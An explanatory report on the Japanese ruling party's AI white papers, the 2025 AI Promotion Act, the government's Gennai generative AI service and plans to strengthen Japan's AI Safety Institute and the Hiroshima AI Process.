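# The Liberal Democratic Party's 2025 AI white paper and Japan's AI strategy after the AI Promotion Act

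## What are the LDP's AI white papers, and what does the AI Promotion Act do?

The AI white papers are policy proposals on artificial intelligence that lawmakers in the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, have published since April 2023. They have no legal force. Each opens with a few pages of argument, then lists what the lawmakers want the government to do, from buying computing power to drafting laws. The papers matter because the party governs and ministries took up many of the proposals within months. In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act, a general law on AI that grew partly out of the second paper.

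The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (AI White Paper 2.0, 2026) counts three earlier white papers. The 2023 and 2024 editions set out most of the ideas that the 2025 edition inherited.

### How a party paper becomes policy

The LDP's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, which the lawmaker Takuya Hirai heads, set up a Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI project team) on 3 February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, became its chair. Akihisa Shiozaki, also a House member, served as executive director, according to a CNET Japan article that nishio reposted in translation in *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*.

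The team holds hearings before it writes a paper. The appendix to the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), a draft of 30 March, lists seven between 3 February and 23 March 2023. The team heard first from officials, then from professors, Microsoft's Japanese arm, the start-up Preferred Networks and the chief operating officer of Stability AI. Four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant sat on a working group that sorted the issues and helped write the paper. For the second paper, the team held 33 sessions and heard from more than 80 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

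The party's Policy Research Council must then approve the text, which turns a project team's opinion into party policy. Taira announced the 2023 paper's approval in those terms, according to an LDP news item that nishio reposted in *AI web3 White Paper*. On 9 May 2023 the team delivered the paper to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. In later years the headquarters took its proposals to the digital minister. On 20 May 2025 it presented Digital Nippon 2025, its yearly package of digital policy proposals, to Taira, who was by then digital minister, according to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). It presented the 2026 package to his successor, Matsumoto, on 21 May, according to the agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026"* (2026).

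After the party delivers a white paper, officials decide what enters government plans. On 11 May 2023, two days after Kishida received the first white paper, a new AI Strategy Council held its first meeting at the prime minister's office. Two days is too short to read a paper and assemble a council, so the government must have been preparing already. The party and the government were also drawing on the same people. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list eight outside members. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, the chair, had spoken at the project team's second session, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony at its fifth. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, had sat on the working group behind the white paper.

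The party body has since changed its name and its place in the hierarchy. In 2023 Taira chaired two project teams, one on AI and one on web3 (services that run on blockchains, such as crypto-assets). The crypto news site Coinlive reported that by early 2025 the headquarters had given the web3 work to a working group under Shiozaki. Later that year a single AI and web3 subcommittee covered both subjects. Taira, who had left the cabinet after Sanae Takaichi became prime minister, became the subcommittee's chair and acting head of the headquarters, according to the crypto exchange bitbank in *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*.

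The heading of the LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an emergency proposal of 19 December 2025, lists the Policy Research Council, the headquarters under it, and the subcommittee under that. The subcommittee also wrote AI White Paper 2.0, and its hearings for that paper ranged from Google DeepMind's Shane Legg on artificial general intelligence to a Visa executive on stablecoins. By October 2026 the headquarters had added AI to its name. Hirai opened the first meeting of the "AI and Digital Society" headquarters on 13 October with a hearing on AI-driven cyberattacks, as Akinai (2026) reported in *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取*.

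### The paper of April 2023

The first white paper was a reaction to ChatGPT and to the fear that Japan would miss out on another technology. The team noted that Japan ranked 29th of 63 countries in a Swiss business school's digital competitiveness table, and that the government had published AI strategies between 2019 and 2022 but planned none for 2023. The English summary, the LDP's *The AI White Paper* (2023), groups the proposals under five headings.

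The first is a new national AI strategy. The team wanted the government to write it quickly and to name a "command tower", a single body in charge of AI policy across the ministries.

Domestic development capacity comes second. The experts the team consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT) with its own resources in the short term. The team therefore recommended building on foreign models for applied work while continuing to fund basic capability at home. It asked for more shared computing power, modeled on a national research institute's AI Bridging Cloud, and for public data in a form developers could use for training. It also asked for a government-led collection of Japanese text, because foreign image generators were producing poor pictures of Japan.

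Under the third heading, government use, the team wanted pilot projects to start immediately. It suggested having AI draft ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, take minutes and check application forms for gaps. A support team inside government would collect what worked and help other offices copy it.

The proposals for private companies are more limited. They include a study of how foundation models would affect Japanese industries, help for small firms to move their systems to the cloud, and a recommendation that larger organisations appoint a chief digital officer.

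The fifth heading, regulation, departs most sharply from earlier policy. Since 2019 the Japanese government had relied on soft law (guidance without penalties) and had not considered hard law (duties the state can enforce) for AI in general. The team called for concrete consideration of measures, including legal ones, on national security, serious human rights violations, and interference with democratic processes. It listed harms such as deepfakes of politicians and state surveillance, but much of its argument for acting was commercial and diplomatic. In the draft it warned that a wide gap between Japanese rules and the international debate would probably isolate Japan's AI market, and that the risks of a framework wholly different from the West's would in time outweigh the benefits. The heading also covers deregulation, through faster use of regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let firms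 test a product under relaxed rules), and guidelines on AI in schools.

A year later, the team reported in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) that most of these proposals had been carried out. Its examples were the AI Strategy Council, an AI Strategy Team of officials, computing resources, training data, support for model development and work on guidelines for business. It also counted the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 effort under Japan's presidency to agree principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. Including that was generous, since the 2023 draft had only urged Japan to take an active part in international rule-making at the G7 and elsewhere. The team gave only examples, so readers can't check the claim of "most" against each proposal. The first request on the list took until December 2025, when the government adopted its first AI Basic Plan, the national plan that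 the Act requires.

### The paper of April 2024 and the "AI-friendly" slogan

The second paper, "New Strategies in Stage II", is dated 11 April 2024. Stage II was the team's name for an unpredictable period with more developers, more users and faster changes in the rules. Half of the paper covers competitiveness and the other half covers safety. The team argued that the two depend on each other because people and firms adopt AI when they trust it, and research can make it safer.

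The competitiveness half covers use, research and infrastructure. Among its more concrete requests:

- guidelines for the use of AI in public administration that deal with confidential information;
- financial support for data centres, to draw in private investment;
- a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer that handles AI work as well as simulation;
- a standing scheme under which public bodies supply their data to AI developers.

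For companies the team now proposed a chief AI officer, where a year earlier it had recommended a chief digital officer.

In the half of the paper on safety, the team kept soft law as the base and asked for only the minimum of hard law. It noted that experts were already warning of a future general AI that people could no longer control, but most of the chapter deals with more immediate problems: false information, fraud, cyberattacks and copyright. The team called for the quick release of the AI Guidelines for Business, a network linking Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) with its counterparts abroad, and a legal framework for AI models with extremely high risks.

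The government met the first of these requests the same month by publishing the guidelines. They had already been through public comment, so the paper had little to do with them. AISI is a better example of the party's influence. According to the 2024 paper, the government set up the institute in line with an emergency proposal that the project team issued in December 2023. The Cabinet Office traces AISI to an instruction that Kishida gave the AI Strategy Council that same month, and dates its creation to February 2024. The two accounts are compatible, but Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes in November 2023, and Japan might well have followed without the party's prompting. The international network of such institutes also came about, and AISI joined it and leads its work on joint testing.

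The slogan of Japanese AI policy comes from the subtitle of the LDP's 2024 white paper. The English summary, *AI White Paper 2024 New Strategies in Stage II* (2024), translates it as "To the most AI-friendly country in the world" and explains this as the country that understands AI best and where it is easiest to research, develop and implement.

AI White Paper 2.0 says the lawmakers had pursued a "most AI-friendly society" since the first paper in spring 2023. But the phrase is absent from both the draft of 30 March 2023 and the summary of 13 April, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023). The closest phrase in the draft is "AI-ready society", which the team took from the government's 2019 strategy. April 2024 is therefore a safer date for the slogan's origin, and the party seems to have revised its history in the later account.

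### From a draft law to the AI Promotion Act

The legal framework that the project team requested in April 2024 already existed in outline. On 16 February 2024, four lawyers, including Okada, and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, had presented the team with an outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". It would have imposed notification and reporting duties on businesses that deal with advanced AI systems, according to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's reading, the motive was largely defensive, as Japan did not want to stand out as a country with inadequate law if advanced AI caused social problems somewhere in the world. This matches the reasoning in the 2023 paper.

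The government's own bill came a year later. The AI Strategy Council issued an interim report in February 2025, and the minister in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, said the bill was based on it (Cabinet Office, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). Shigeru Ishiba's cabinet approved the bill the same month, and the Diet passed it on 28 May 2025. The law took effect on 4 June 2025, except for some provisions, according to the government's overview of the enacted text (Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*), although CSIS gives 28 May as the start date.

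The government justified the law by saying that Japan was behind in AI and that the public was uneasy about the technology. The supporting figures are in the Cabinet Office's one-page overview of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*.

| Measure | Survey | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI in 2023 | Stanford AI Index, 2024 | $0.7 billion | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | not given |
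| Individuals who use generative AI | Communications ministry white paper, 2024 edition | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | Communications ministry white paper, 2024 edition | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | KPMG, 2023 | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | KPMG, 2023 | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

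Japan's private investment in AI was about a hundredth of the American figure and ranked twelfth in the world. All of these numbers were at least a year old when the bill reached the Diet, which is a long time for data on the use of generative AI. They are good evidence that Japan had been slow, but it is less clear that they justify this particular law. More than three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted AI regulated, the highest share of the four countries surveyed, yet the act contains no new regulation in the ordinary sense.

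CSIS attributes Japan's preference for soft law to a public that is relatively relaxed about AI. This and KPMG's finding can both be true, because KPMG asked about rules for the AI that people use now, while CSIS is referring to fears of a future AI that threatens humanity. CSIS considers those fears weaker in Japan than in the West.

### What the Act provides

CSIS describes the Act as a "basic law", which sets a direction, assigns responsibilities and leaves the detail to later measures. The Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister leads. Every cabinet minister is a member, and the headquarters can ask other public bodies to cooperate. This is close to the command tower that the project team wanted in 2023. The Act also requires the government to draw up the AI Basic Plan, which sets out its policy for promoting AI research, development and use.

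Much of the rest promotes AI through research funding, shared facilities, training and education. To address risk, the government writes guidelines in line with international norms and gathers information on how AI is developing. Where AI has infringed people's rights or interests, the government analyses the case and considers countermeasures. It can then give businesses guidance and advice, and inform the public. Article 16 contains these powers to investigate and advise. Existing criminal law and industry-specific laws continue to apply, so using AI to commit fraud is still a crime.

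The Act requires businesses to cooperate with measures the state takes under it. This is the only firm duty that the government's overview places on them, and there is no penalty for breaching it, for example by ignoring a request for information. The government can still publish what it has learned, which may be enough to persuade a firm that cares about its reputation in Japan to comply. CSIS thinks soft law may work there because most businesses accept such norms as part of their relationship with government. It also concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors will not follow them. It also worries that few officials outside two ministries know much about AI, and that the Japanese civil service generally hires for life.

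The lawmakers call the February 2024 draft the foundation of the Act. That is historically fair, since the draft put legislation on the agenda, but the Act omits the draft's central feature, reporting duties for the developers of advanced AI. The Act keeps nearly all of the party's proposals for promoting AI. It leaves the proposals for binding rules to a supplementary provision under which the government is to review the Act and take further measures if necessary. That provision was used within eighteen months, when a Cabinet Office working group put forward an outline with safety and reporting duties for high-performance AI, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

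## What did the 2025 paper propose for government and industry?

The LDP gave its 2025 proposals, the Digital Nippon 2025 package, to Taira at a meeting on 20 May, eight days before the Diet passed the AI bill. Searches found neither the full text of that package nor a separate paper titled "AI White Paper 2025". The best evidence of what the lawmakers asked for is therefore a short Digital Agency notice about the meeting, which lists the subjects of the proposals but no amounts or deadlines. The detailed commitments of that summer, such as chief AI officers in the ministries, come from government documents, and only some of those commitments have a visible link to the party.

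### Identifying the 2025 edition

In AI White Paper 2.0, the lawmakers count three earlier editions. One is presumably from 2025, though they do not name it, and it may well have been part of Digital Nippon 2025. The party has published its AI papers both separately and in such packages. The 2024 paper came out on its own, forty days before that year's package, whereas AI White Paper 2.0 appeared as part of Digital Nippon 2026, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*. A package can also include a complete paper on another subject. For example, the contents list of the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024) includes the party's web3 white paper.

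The headquarters has published Digital Nippon every year since 2010, long before the AI papers. In the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023), it took credit for a basic law on cybersecurity, another on the use of public and private data, and the creation of the Digital Agency. The 2023 package dealt mainly with how a country with a shrinking population could keep its public services running without more staff or money. The 2025 package came out in the year that the 2023 package had set for completing Japan's digital foundations.

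The package was written before the AI Promotion Act passed, so it is not literally a strategy "after" the Act. The lawmakers knew roughly what the law would contain and could plan for it to pass, but they could not respond to how the government used it. On 2 June, five days after the vote, the government's AI Strategy Council discussed the next steps in a half-hour meeting that Ishiba attended. The papers listed in the Cabinet Office's minutes include one on how to proceed with AI policy.

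### The goals and the "AI-friendly country"

According to the Digital Agency's notice, the package covered data strategy, AI implementation and digital skills training. The lawmakers also asked the agency to make a fresh start in keeping with its founding ideas.

The notice is a machine translation that garbles the description of the fresh start. It calls the plan "digitalisation 2.0", which "would promote the Digital Agency of society as a whole". The Japanese words for "Digital Agency" and "digitalisation" differ by one character, and the software seems to have swapped them. The lawmakers were probably asking for a "Digital Agency 2.0" that would promote the digitalisation of society as a whole. That reading fits the agency's activity report of September 2025, where a chapter on strengthening the organisation is headed "Toward Digital Agency 2.0". The agency planned to reorganise itself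 around AI and data, and to do more policy work and software development in-house.

If this reading is right, the phrase is the clearest trace of the 2025 package in a government plan. But the phrase may not have originated with the party. Taira was running the agency at the time, and he or his officials could have suggested it to his former colleagues on the AI project team.

The notice does not mention an AI-friendly country. The lawmakers presumably still had that aim in 2025, and their last known definition of it before the package is the one from 2024.

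By the end of July 2025 the government was using the slogan too. *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* (Kiuchi, 2025), a set of slides by the science minister, paired it with the aim of making Japan the most attractive destination for researchers. The Japanese wording differs slightly, because the party borrowed the English word "friendly" while the government speaks of the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI. English translations hide this difference. For example, the title of the first chapter of the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) includes "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government's version also leaves out the party's ambition that Japan should understand AI better than anyone else.

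### New rules for ministries

On government adoption, the notice records only the general subject of implementing AI. But within a month of the handover, the government made two decisions that set the terms for ministries.

On 27 May 2025 a committee under the government's council on the digital society adopted a guideline on buying and using generative AI. Ministries were to use the technology in a wide range of work and set up a system to supervise it, with a chief AI officer in each ministry, according to the Digital Agency's slides on the government's AI service, *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026).

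The guideline came only a week after the handover, too soon for the package to have prompted it. The party's 2024 paper is a more plausible influence, since its Japanese summary lists the request for such a guideline first among the proposals. The government study group's interim report behind the AI bill also called for the proper procurement and use of AI by government, according to its official summary. The chief AI officers are newer, at least for ministries. In 2024 the party had proposed the post for companies.

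The cabinet adopted the second document, the yearly priority plan for digital policy, on 13 June. Its section on AI, in the Digital Agency's summary of the plan, has three main elements:

- a shared AI platform for government, under the provisional name "Government AI";
- chief AI officers and an advisory board on advanced uses of AI;
- joint work with local governments and private companies.

The plan gives the party's ideas a firmer place in government because ministries work from it. Like Digital Nippon 2025, it covers AI, data and digital skills, but any digital ministry would deal with these subjects. The plan came 24 days after the handover, so the party may have influenced the final wording but is unlikely to have supplied the main ideas at that stage.

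A longer-term connection is easier to document. According to the English translation of the Digital Agency's *Priority Plan for the Advancement of a Digital Society* (2025), the plan also serves as the basic plan required by the law on public and private data, one of the laws for which the party credits Digital Nippon. The communications ministry's website also has a copy of the party's 2024 AI paper labeled "reference material 4-2", which suggests that the ministry circulated it at a meeting.

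The proposals for local government are the least developed. The plan mentions sharing and jointly buying digital tools, and the advisory board looked at the subject at its first meeting on 18 September 2025. Its briefing paper covered a survey of how local authorities used generative AI, a draft report from a communications ministry working group and Tokyo's own AI strategy. It also compared Japan's procurement rules with other countries'. The Basic Plan of December 2025 put the communications ministry in charge of spreading good examples among local authorities. In 2023, the party had wanted a support team to do much the same job.

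### Gennai, from 1,100 to 180,000 staff

A small version of the shared platform in the June plan already existed. The Digital Agency had built a generative AI service called Gennai in-house and opened it to all its staff on 7 May 2025, almost two weeks before it received the party's package. Gennai offers general tools for chat, drafting, summaries and translation. By August 2025 it also had 20 specialised tools, including a legal research assistant called Lawsy, a search tool for past answers in the Diet and a checker for official writing style.

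The search tool resembles the party's suggestion in its 2023 paper that AI draft ministers' answers. Both ideas probably arose because officials spend a great deal of time preparing for the Diet, so one need not have led to the other.

Access grew quickly. The figures below come from the Digital Agency's February 2026 slides, except the July figure, which comes from the revised Basic Plan.

| Date of figure | Who has or will have access | Status |
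|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 1,100 Digital Agency staff | In use |
| December 2025 | More than 100,000 government staff from May 2026 | Instruction from Prime Minister Takaichi |
| February 2026 | About 130,000, covering all staff at ministry headquarters and some in regional offices | Plan for May 2026 |
| July 2026 | 180,000 government staff | Reported in the revised Basic Plan |
| February 2026 | Up to about 280,000 government staff | Plan for fiscal 2027 onwards |

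The service reached 180,000 employees, about 50,000 more than the number of accounts planned in February. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) described this as the largest deployment in the country's public sector. The expansion is still a trial. A supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥4.4 billion for the whole Government AI programme, which also includes new applications, datasets and technical support. From April 2027, each ministry that wants to keep using Gennai is to pay for it from its own budget. Whether ministries choose to do so will be a better test of its value than the number of accounts, because they will have to give up something else to keep it.

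None of the figures in the table measures how much people use the service. The most detailed usage data cover Digital Agency staff from May to July 2025 and count everyone who ran a given application at least once. Chat had 717 users, about 65% of the staff, while drafting had 378, summaries 324 and proofreading 305. Because these counts don't separate one-time users from daily ones, they give only an upper limit on the number of regular users. The agency also employs many technology specialists, so other ministries may well be slower to adopt the service.

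The ten most popular applications were all general tools. The tenth, which extracts text from web pages, had 114 users, so none of the specialised applications the agency had built for administrative work can have had more than that. Three months is a short trial, and a tool for checking travel expense rules was bound to attract fewer people than a chatbot. Still, most staff seem to have been drawn to Gennai at first by the kind of AI they could have found in any commercial product.

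The agency has better data on an internal dashboard that tracks use, but the dashboard is not public. One aim of the 2026 trial was to work out how to measure the effects of AI, so the government was expanding the service before it had decided how to judge it. The December plan promised measures to get senior officials and managers to use AI first, which suggests that ministers did not expect staff to change their habits just because they had accounts.

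National targets have a similar weakness. In a 2026 submission, Miku Hirano of Cinnamon AI, a member of the government's growth strategy council, complained that the Basic Plan had no numerical target for AI use. Hirano noted that an often-cited usage rate of 19.1% included people who had tried AI only once. Hirano proposed separate counts of people who use AI for work at least three times a week and people who use it at least ten times a day and feel that it makes them more efficient. The same measures would work for Gennai.

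The most impressive results in the Digital Agency's slides came from its specialists. In the summer of 2025, the agriculture ministry surveyed rice farmers about their production plans and received 8,095 replies. Ministry officials drew up more than 20 hypotheses, and the Digital Agency used AI to test them against the replies. The agency estimates that this cut two months of work for one person to about three days. It also sorted 38,000 public comments for a bureau of the land ministry, under a service that normally returns results in about a week. For the police, it filtered social media posts that might be recruiting people for crimes, reducing the number officers had to read to about a third.

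These gains are plausible, but the time saved on the rice survey is the agency's own estimate. The slides also include no error rates, and a missed recruitment post could matter a lot. Because experts did the work on request, the examples provide little evidence of how useful a Gennai account is to an ordinary official. The agency planned to offer its public-comment sorting tool through Gennai, which would show whether other staff can get similar results.

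There is little documentary evidence that the party influenced Gennai. The Digital Agency's slides list the main government decisions behind the programme, from the June 2025 priority plan to the Basic Plan, but no party paper. Government documents often leave out party proposals, so this does not prove that the lawmakers had no effect. They had been asking for AI in government since 2023, and one of them was the minister in charge when Gennai started. This probably helped. The 2025 package came too late to have launched the service, and the clearest push to expand it came from Takaichi, who put expansion first among seven instructions to ministers on 19 December 2025.

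The lawmakers were not satisfied with the result. Their AI White Paper 2.0 described the current programme as the stage at which officials adopt tools, and called for ministries to redesign their procedures, staffing and procurement on the assumption that AI is always running. The Digital Agency has a similar aim for around 2030.

### Proposals for industry

The record of the 2025 package contains even less about industry. The two subjects in the agency's notice that concern companies most directly, data and skills, were not new. The project team had asked for public data for AI developers in both earlier papers, and data strategy was the theme of the whole 2024 Digital Nippon package. The 2024 AI paper included training people, which it presented as a way to make the country more competitive and safer.

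By then, the government's June priority plan had called for better data sharing in fields such as medicine, finance, education and agriculture. As part of the Gennai programme, the Digital Agency is also assembling official texts in a form that AI can use. The collection includes laws, Diet records and almost 80 years of the official gazette, starting in May 1947. It is mainly meant to improve the government's own tools, so it only partly meets the party's request for data to help private developers.

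Computing power, chips and robotics do not appear in the notice. Computing power was a theme in both 2023 and 2024, so the lawmakers may have repeated some of those requests in 2025. No similar evidence links the government's later proposals on chips and robots to the package.

The economy ministry's *AI政策の動向について* (2025), an overview from November, sets out those proposals. The ministry was subsidising computing power for AI and giving developers a place to try the latest chips. It was encouraging companies to plan data centres together with the power and communications networks they need. Among AI models, it concentrated on those trained on a particular industry's data, and it helped their developers obtain computing power and data. It also supported AI for robots and used skills standards and national examinations to train workers.

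The known funding amounts also come from the government. In her December instructions, Takaichi cited more than ¥400 billion for AI measures in that autumn's economic package and promised to invest over ¥1 trillion "for the time being". She also announced a tax break for investment and told the economy minister to develop a Japanese foundation model for robots. Digital Nippon 2025 had come out seven months earlier, under a different prime minister.

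The government can also support its industrial policy by using domestic models. In October 2025, Digital Agency staff could choose between three American models on Gennai, one from Amazon and two from Anthropic. For the 2026 trial, the agency invited Japanese companies to submit models. It wanted these to suit Japanese vocabulary and respect the country's culture and values, and planned to use them fully from fiscal 2027. This follows the project team's 2023 advice to use foreign models while building up domestic capability. Japanese developers could gain a customer with up to 280,000 users.

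That is probably not enough to build an industry. In May 2026, after three years of proposals, the lawmakers wrote that Japan was still far behind other major countries in AI investment, corporate adoption and talent.

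## How did the 2025 paper treat safety and international coordination?

The Digital Agency's notice about the Digital Nippon 2025 package does not mention safety, AISI or cooperation with other countries. It is therefore unclear which harms the lawmakers named in May 2025, whether they discussed loss of control or other catastrophic risks, and whether they wanted new legal duties. Their views are better documented before and after that date. The last of the 2024 white paper's three chapters is about safety. On 19 December 2025 the same party headquarters issued an emergency proposal on AISI, asking the government to double the institute's staff and prepare it to test the world's most advanced models before release.

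### From the 2024 chapter to the emergency proposal

The safety chapter of the LDP's 2024 paper has four parts: governance, false information, further work on AI safety, and copyright and other intellectual property. On governance, the project team wanted a law for the riskiest models and otherwise relied on companies to assess and reduce their own risks.

The requests on false information were more specific. According to the paper's Japanese summary, the team wanted the government to draw up comprehensive measures by about the summer of 2024, including rule changes if necessary. It also asked companies to carry out in Japan the commitments that technology firms had made in the February 2024 Munich accord to counter deceptive AI content in elections. The further safety work was mainly international, with AISI as Japan's hub for evaluating AI safety and its link to similar institutes abroad.

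A subcommittee of the government's Cultural Council issued a "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" in March 2024, a month before the white paper, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). In late 2025, intellectual property officials still described a mixed approach to copyright in which law, technology and contracts each had a role, according to Cabinet Office minutes of a government meeting.

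The government had settled its general approach to risk by the time the lawmakers finished the 2025 package. The interim report behind the AI bill recommended combining existing laws with guidance and continuing to study further rules for future risks. The Digital Agency's notice doesn't show whether the lawmakers accepted this approach or repeated their 2024 request for a law on the riskiest models.

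The December proposal is much narrower than the 2024 chapter. The only specific harm it mentions is cyberattacks that use AI. It does not discuss elections, copyright or loss of control, although tests of the most advanced models could in principle look for signs of loss of control. It proposes no new duties for developers. The narrower focus matches a trend abroad. The Cabinet Office told its advisers that safety institutes in the leading countries were concentrating on "security" and "standards", and noted that Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

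### What AISI does

AISI had about 30 staff in December 2025. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. In a July 2025 presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) counted 12 ministries and agencies, plus five related organisations, as participants. The Cabinet Office's list has 13 ministries and agencies, including the National Security Secretariat, the police and the defence ministry. The related organisations are the IPA and four research institutes, one of which runs the AI Bridging Cloud that the lawmakers wanted to expand.

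The institute studies safety standards, develops methods for evaluating AI systems and deals with its counterparts abroad. In 2024 it published a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and another to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Companies can use both on their own products. Testing an unreleased model in-house is a different job that requires access to the model, computing power and specialists who know how to make it misbehave.

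AISI cannot compel a developer to submit a model, and the AI Promotion Act sets no penalty for refusing to cooperate. The institute therefore has to persuade developers that testing would benefit them.

In its 2025 report, the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) says being inside government is an advantage because it can promote national safety policy directly. It adds that coordination is harder because countries organise this work differently. One drawback of the arrangement is that the economy ministry, which shares responsibility for AISI, also subsidises AI developers, although AISI is meant to be a neutral third party, according to the Cabinet Office. AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, comes from the insurance group Sompo, where the Cabinet Office lists her as a managing executive officer and chief data officer.

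### The emergency proposal of December 2025

The LDP's emergency proposal set the goal of having developers around the world commission AISI to evaluate their frontier models, the most capable ones, before announcing or releasing them. AISI would at first rely on other public bodies and private organisations for much of the work, then build its own research base and testing capacity. It would also seek cooperation agreements with the major developers.

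The other goal was to strengthen AISI's ability to evaluate cybersecurity. The lawmakers said a contest between AI attacks and AI defence was already becoming visible. They wanted AISI to work on this with institutes abroad and to recruit cybersecurity specialists.

To reach these goals, they made five requests:

- The government should use the UK institute as its benchmark for the number and quality of AISI's staff. It should start by properly spending the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, then expand AISI quickly from 30 people, with 60 as the target.
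- Every ministry should second staff to AISI, and those involved in digital policy should send several people each. The lawmakers argued that all ministries need their own experts in AI safety and security.
- AISI should be able to hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, and to pay them more than civil servants.
- The Cabinet Office should become one of AISI's supervising ministries. It and the economy ministry should provide a stable operating grant, partly so that AISI can have full-time staff on site.
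- The government should consider hosting an AI summit in Japan soon.

The proposal gives no yen amount for the grant and no deadline for reaching 60 staff. The requests on pay and full-time staff suggest that the lawmakers saw recruitment as the main obstacle. Secondments would raise the headcount faster than outside hiring, but officials on loan from other ministries are unlikely to be able to find dangerous capabilities in a new model. The technical ability of a 60-person staff could therefore vary widely depending on where they were recruited.

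The lawmakers also did not say whether developers would pay for the proposed tests, whether AISI would publish the results, or what would happen if AISI found a serious problem shortly before a launch. Under the law as it stood, the developer could still release the model.

The UK institute is a natural benchmark because it already does this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. This is encouraging for Japan, whose AISI is unlikely to match AI companies' salaries even if it can pay more than the civil service.

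The government was already planning to strengthen AISI when the lawmakers called for it. Earlier that autumn, when the AI Basic Plan was still an outline, the minister responsible for it told the Cabinet Office meeting that she wanted to speed up that work. The supplementary budget was also in place, as is clear from the first request. The government's summary of the draft plan also lists a stronger AISI under AI governance. The party's main contribution was to add a number and a model to the government's general promise to strengthen AISI.

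It is unclear how much of this the government has delivered. The cabinet adopted the Basic Plan four days after the proposal, and the version Japan's Cabinet Office published in July 2026 includes the aim of identifying AI risks promptly and acting on them in advance. Neither is evidence that AISI has reached 60 staff, gained freedom over pay or received a stable grant. In November 2026, almost a year after the proposal and during a surge in cyberattacks, Japan planned to seek early access to data on software vulnerabilities from American AI companies, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI firms*. This suggests that any agreements Japan had by then did not give it all the information it needed.

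### The Hiroshima AI Process and its reporting scheme

Japan's strongest claim to leadership on AI rules is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in May 2023 after their summit in Hiroshima. In October 2023 they published 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with a more detailed code of conduct. They later extended the principles to everyone who designs, supplies or uses such systems, and added a twelfth that encourages people to learn about AI and share information about risks such as disinformation.

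The code is voluntary. To monitor how developers apply it, the G7 agreed on a questionnaire in December 2024, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The Japan AI Safety Institute reports that 25 organisations had submitted answers by March 2026. Nine of them were Japanese companies.

Twenty-five is a modest number for a worldwide scheme, and the large Japanese share suggests that the host country's encouragement mattered. The answers are useful because they let outsiders compare what companies say about their safety work. But each organisation describes its own practices, so the scheme cannot replace the independent tests that the lawmakers wanted from AISI.

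The Hiroshima process has also shaped policy inside Japan. The interim report behind the AI bill called for a national guideline in line with the Hiroshima principles, and the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December 2025, the day of the LDP's emergency proposal. Japan thus based its domestic guidance on international norms it had helped to write. This reduces conflicting demands on companies that operate in several countries. It also fits one of the main aims CSIS identifies in Japanese AI policy, which is to make different countries' rules work together.

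### Institutes, developers and the Global South

In 2024 the project team requested a network of safety institutes. By the time the Cabinet Office described the network to its advisers, it had ten members, including the United States and the European Union. AISI is a small institute, and its lead role in joint testing gives it experience evaluating models alongside better-equipped partners and some influence over their methods. The role does not guarantee access to unreleased models, which depends on the developers.

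Agreements with developers are therefore more important for the December goal. At least one existed by late 2025, a memorandum of cooperation between AISI and an AI company that the minister welcomed, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. A memorandum can lead to testing, but it may cover little more than exchanges of information. The lawmakers implied that AISI did not yet have enough agreements when they asked it to "actively" conclude more.

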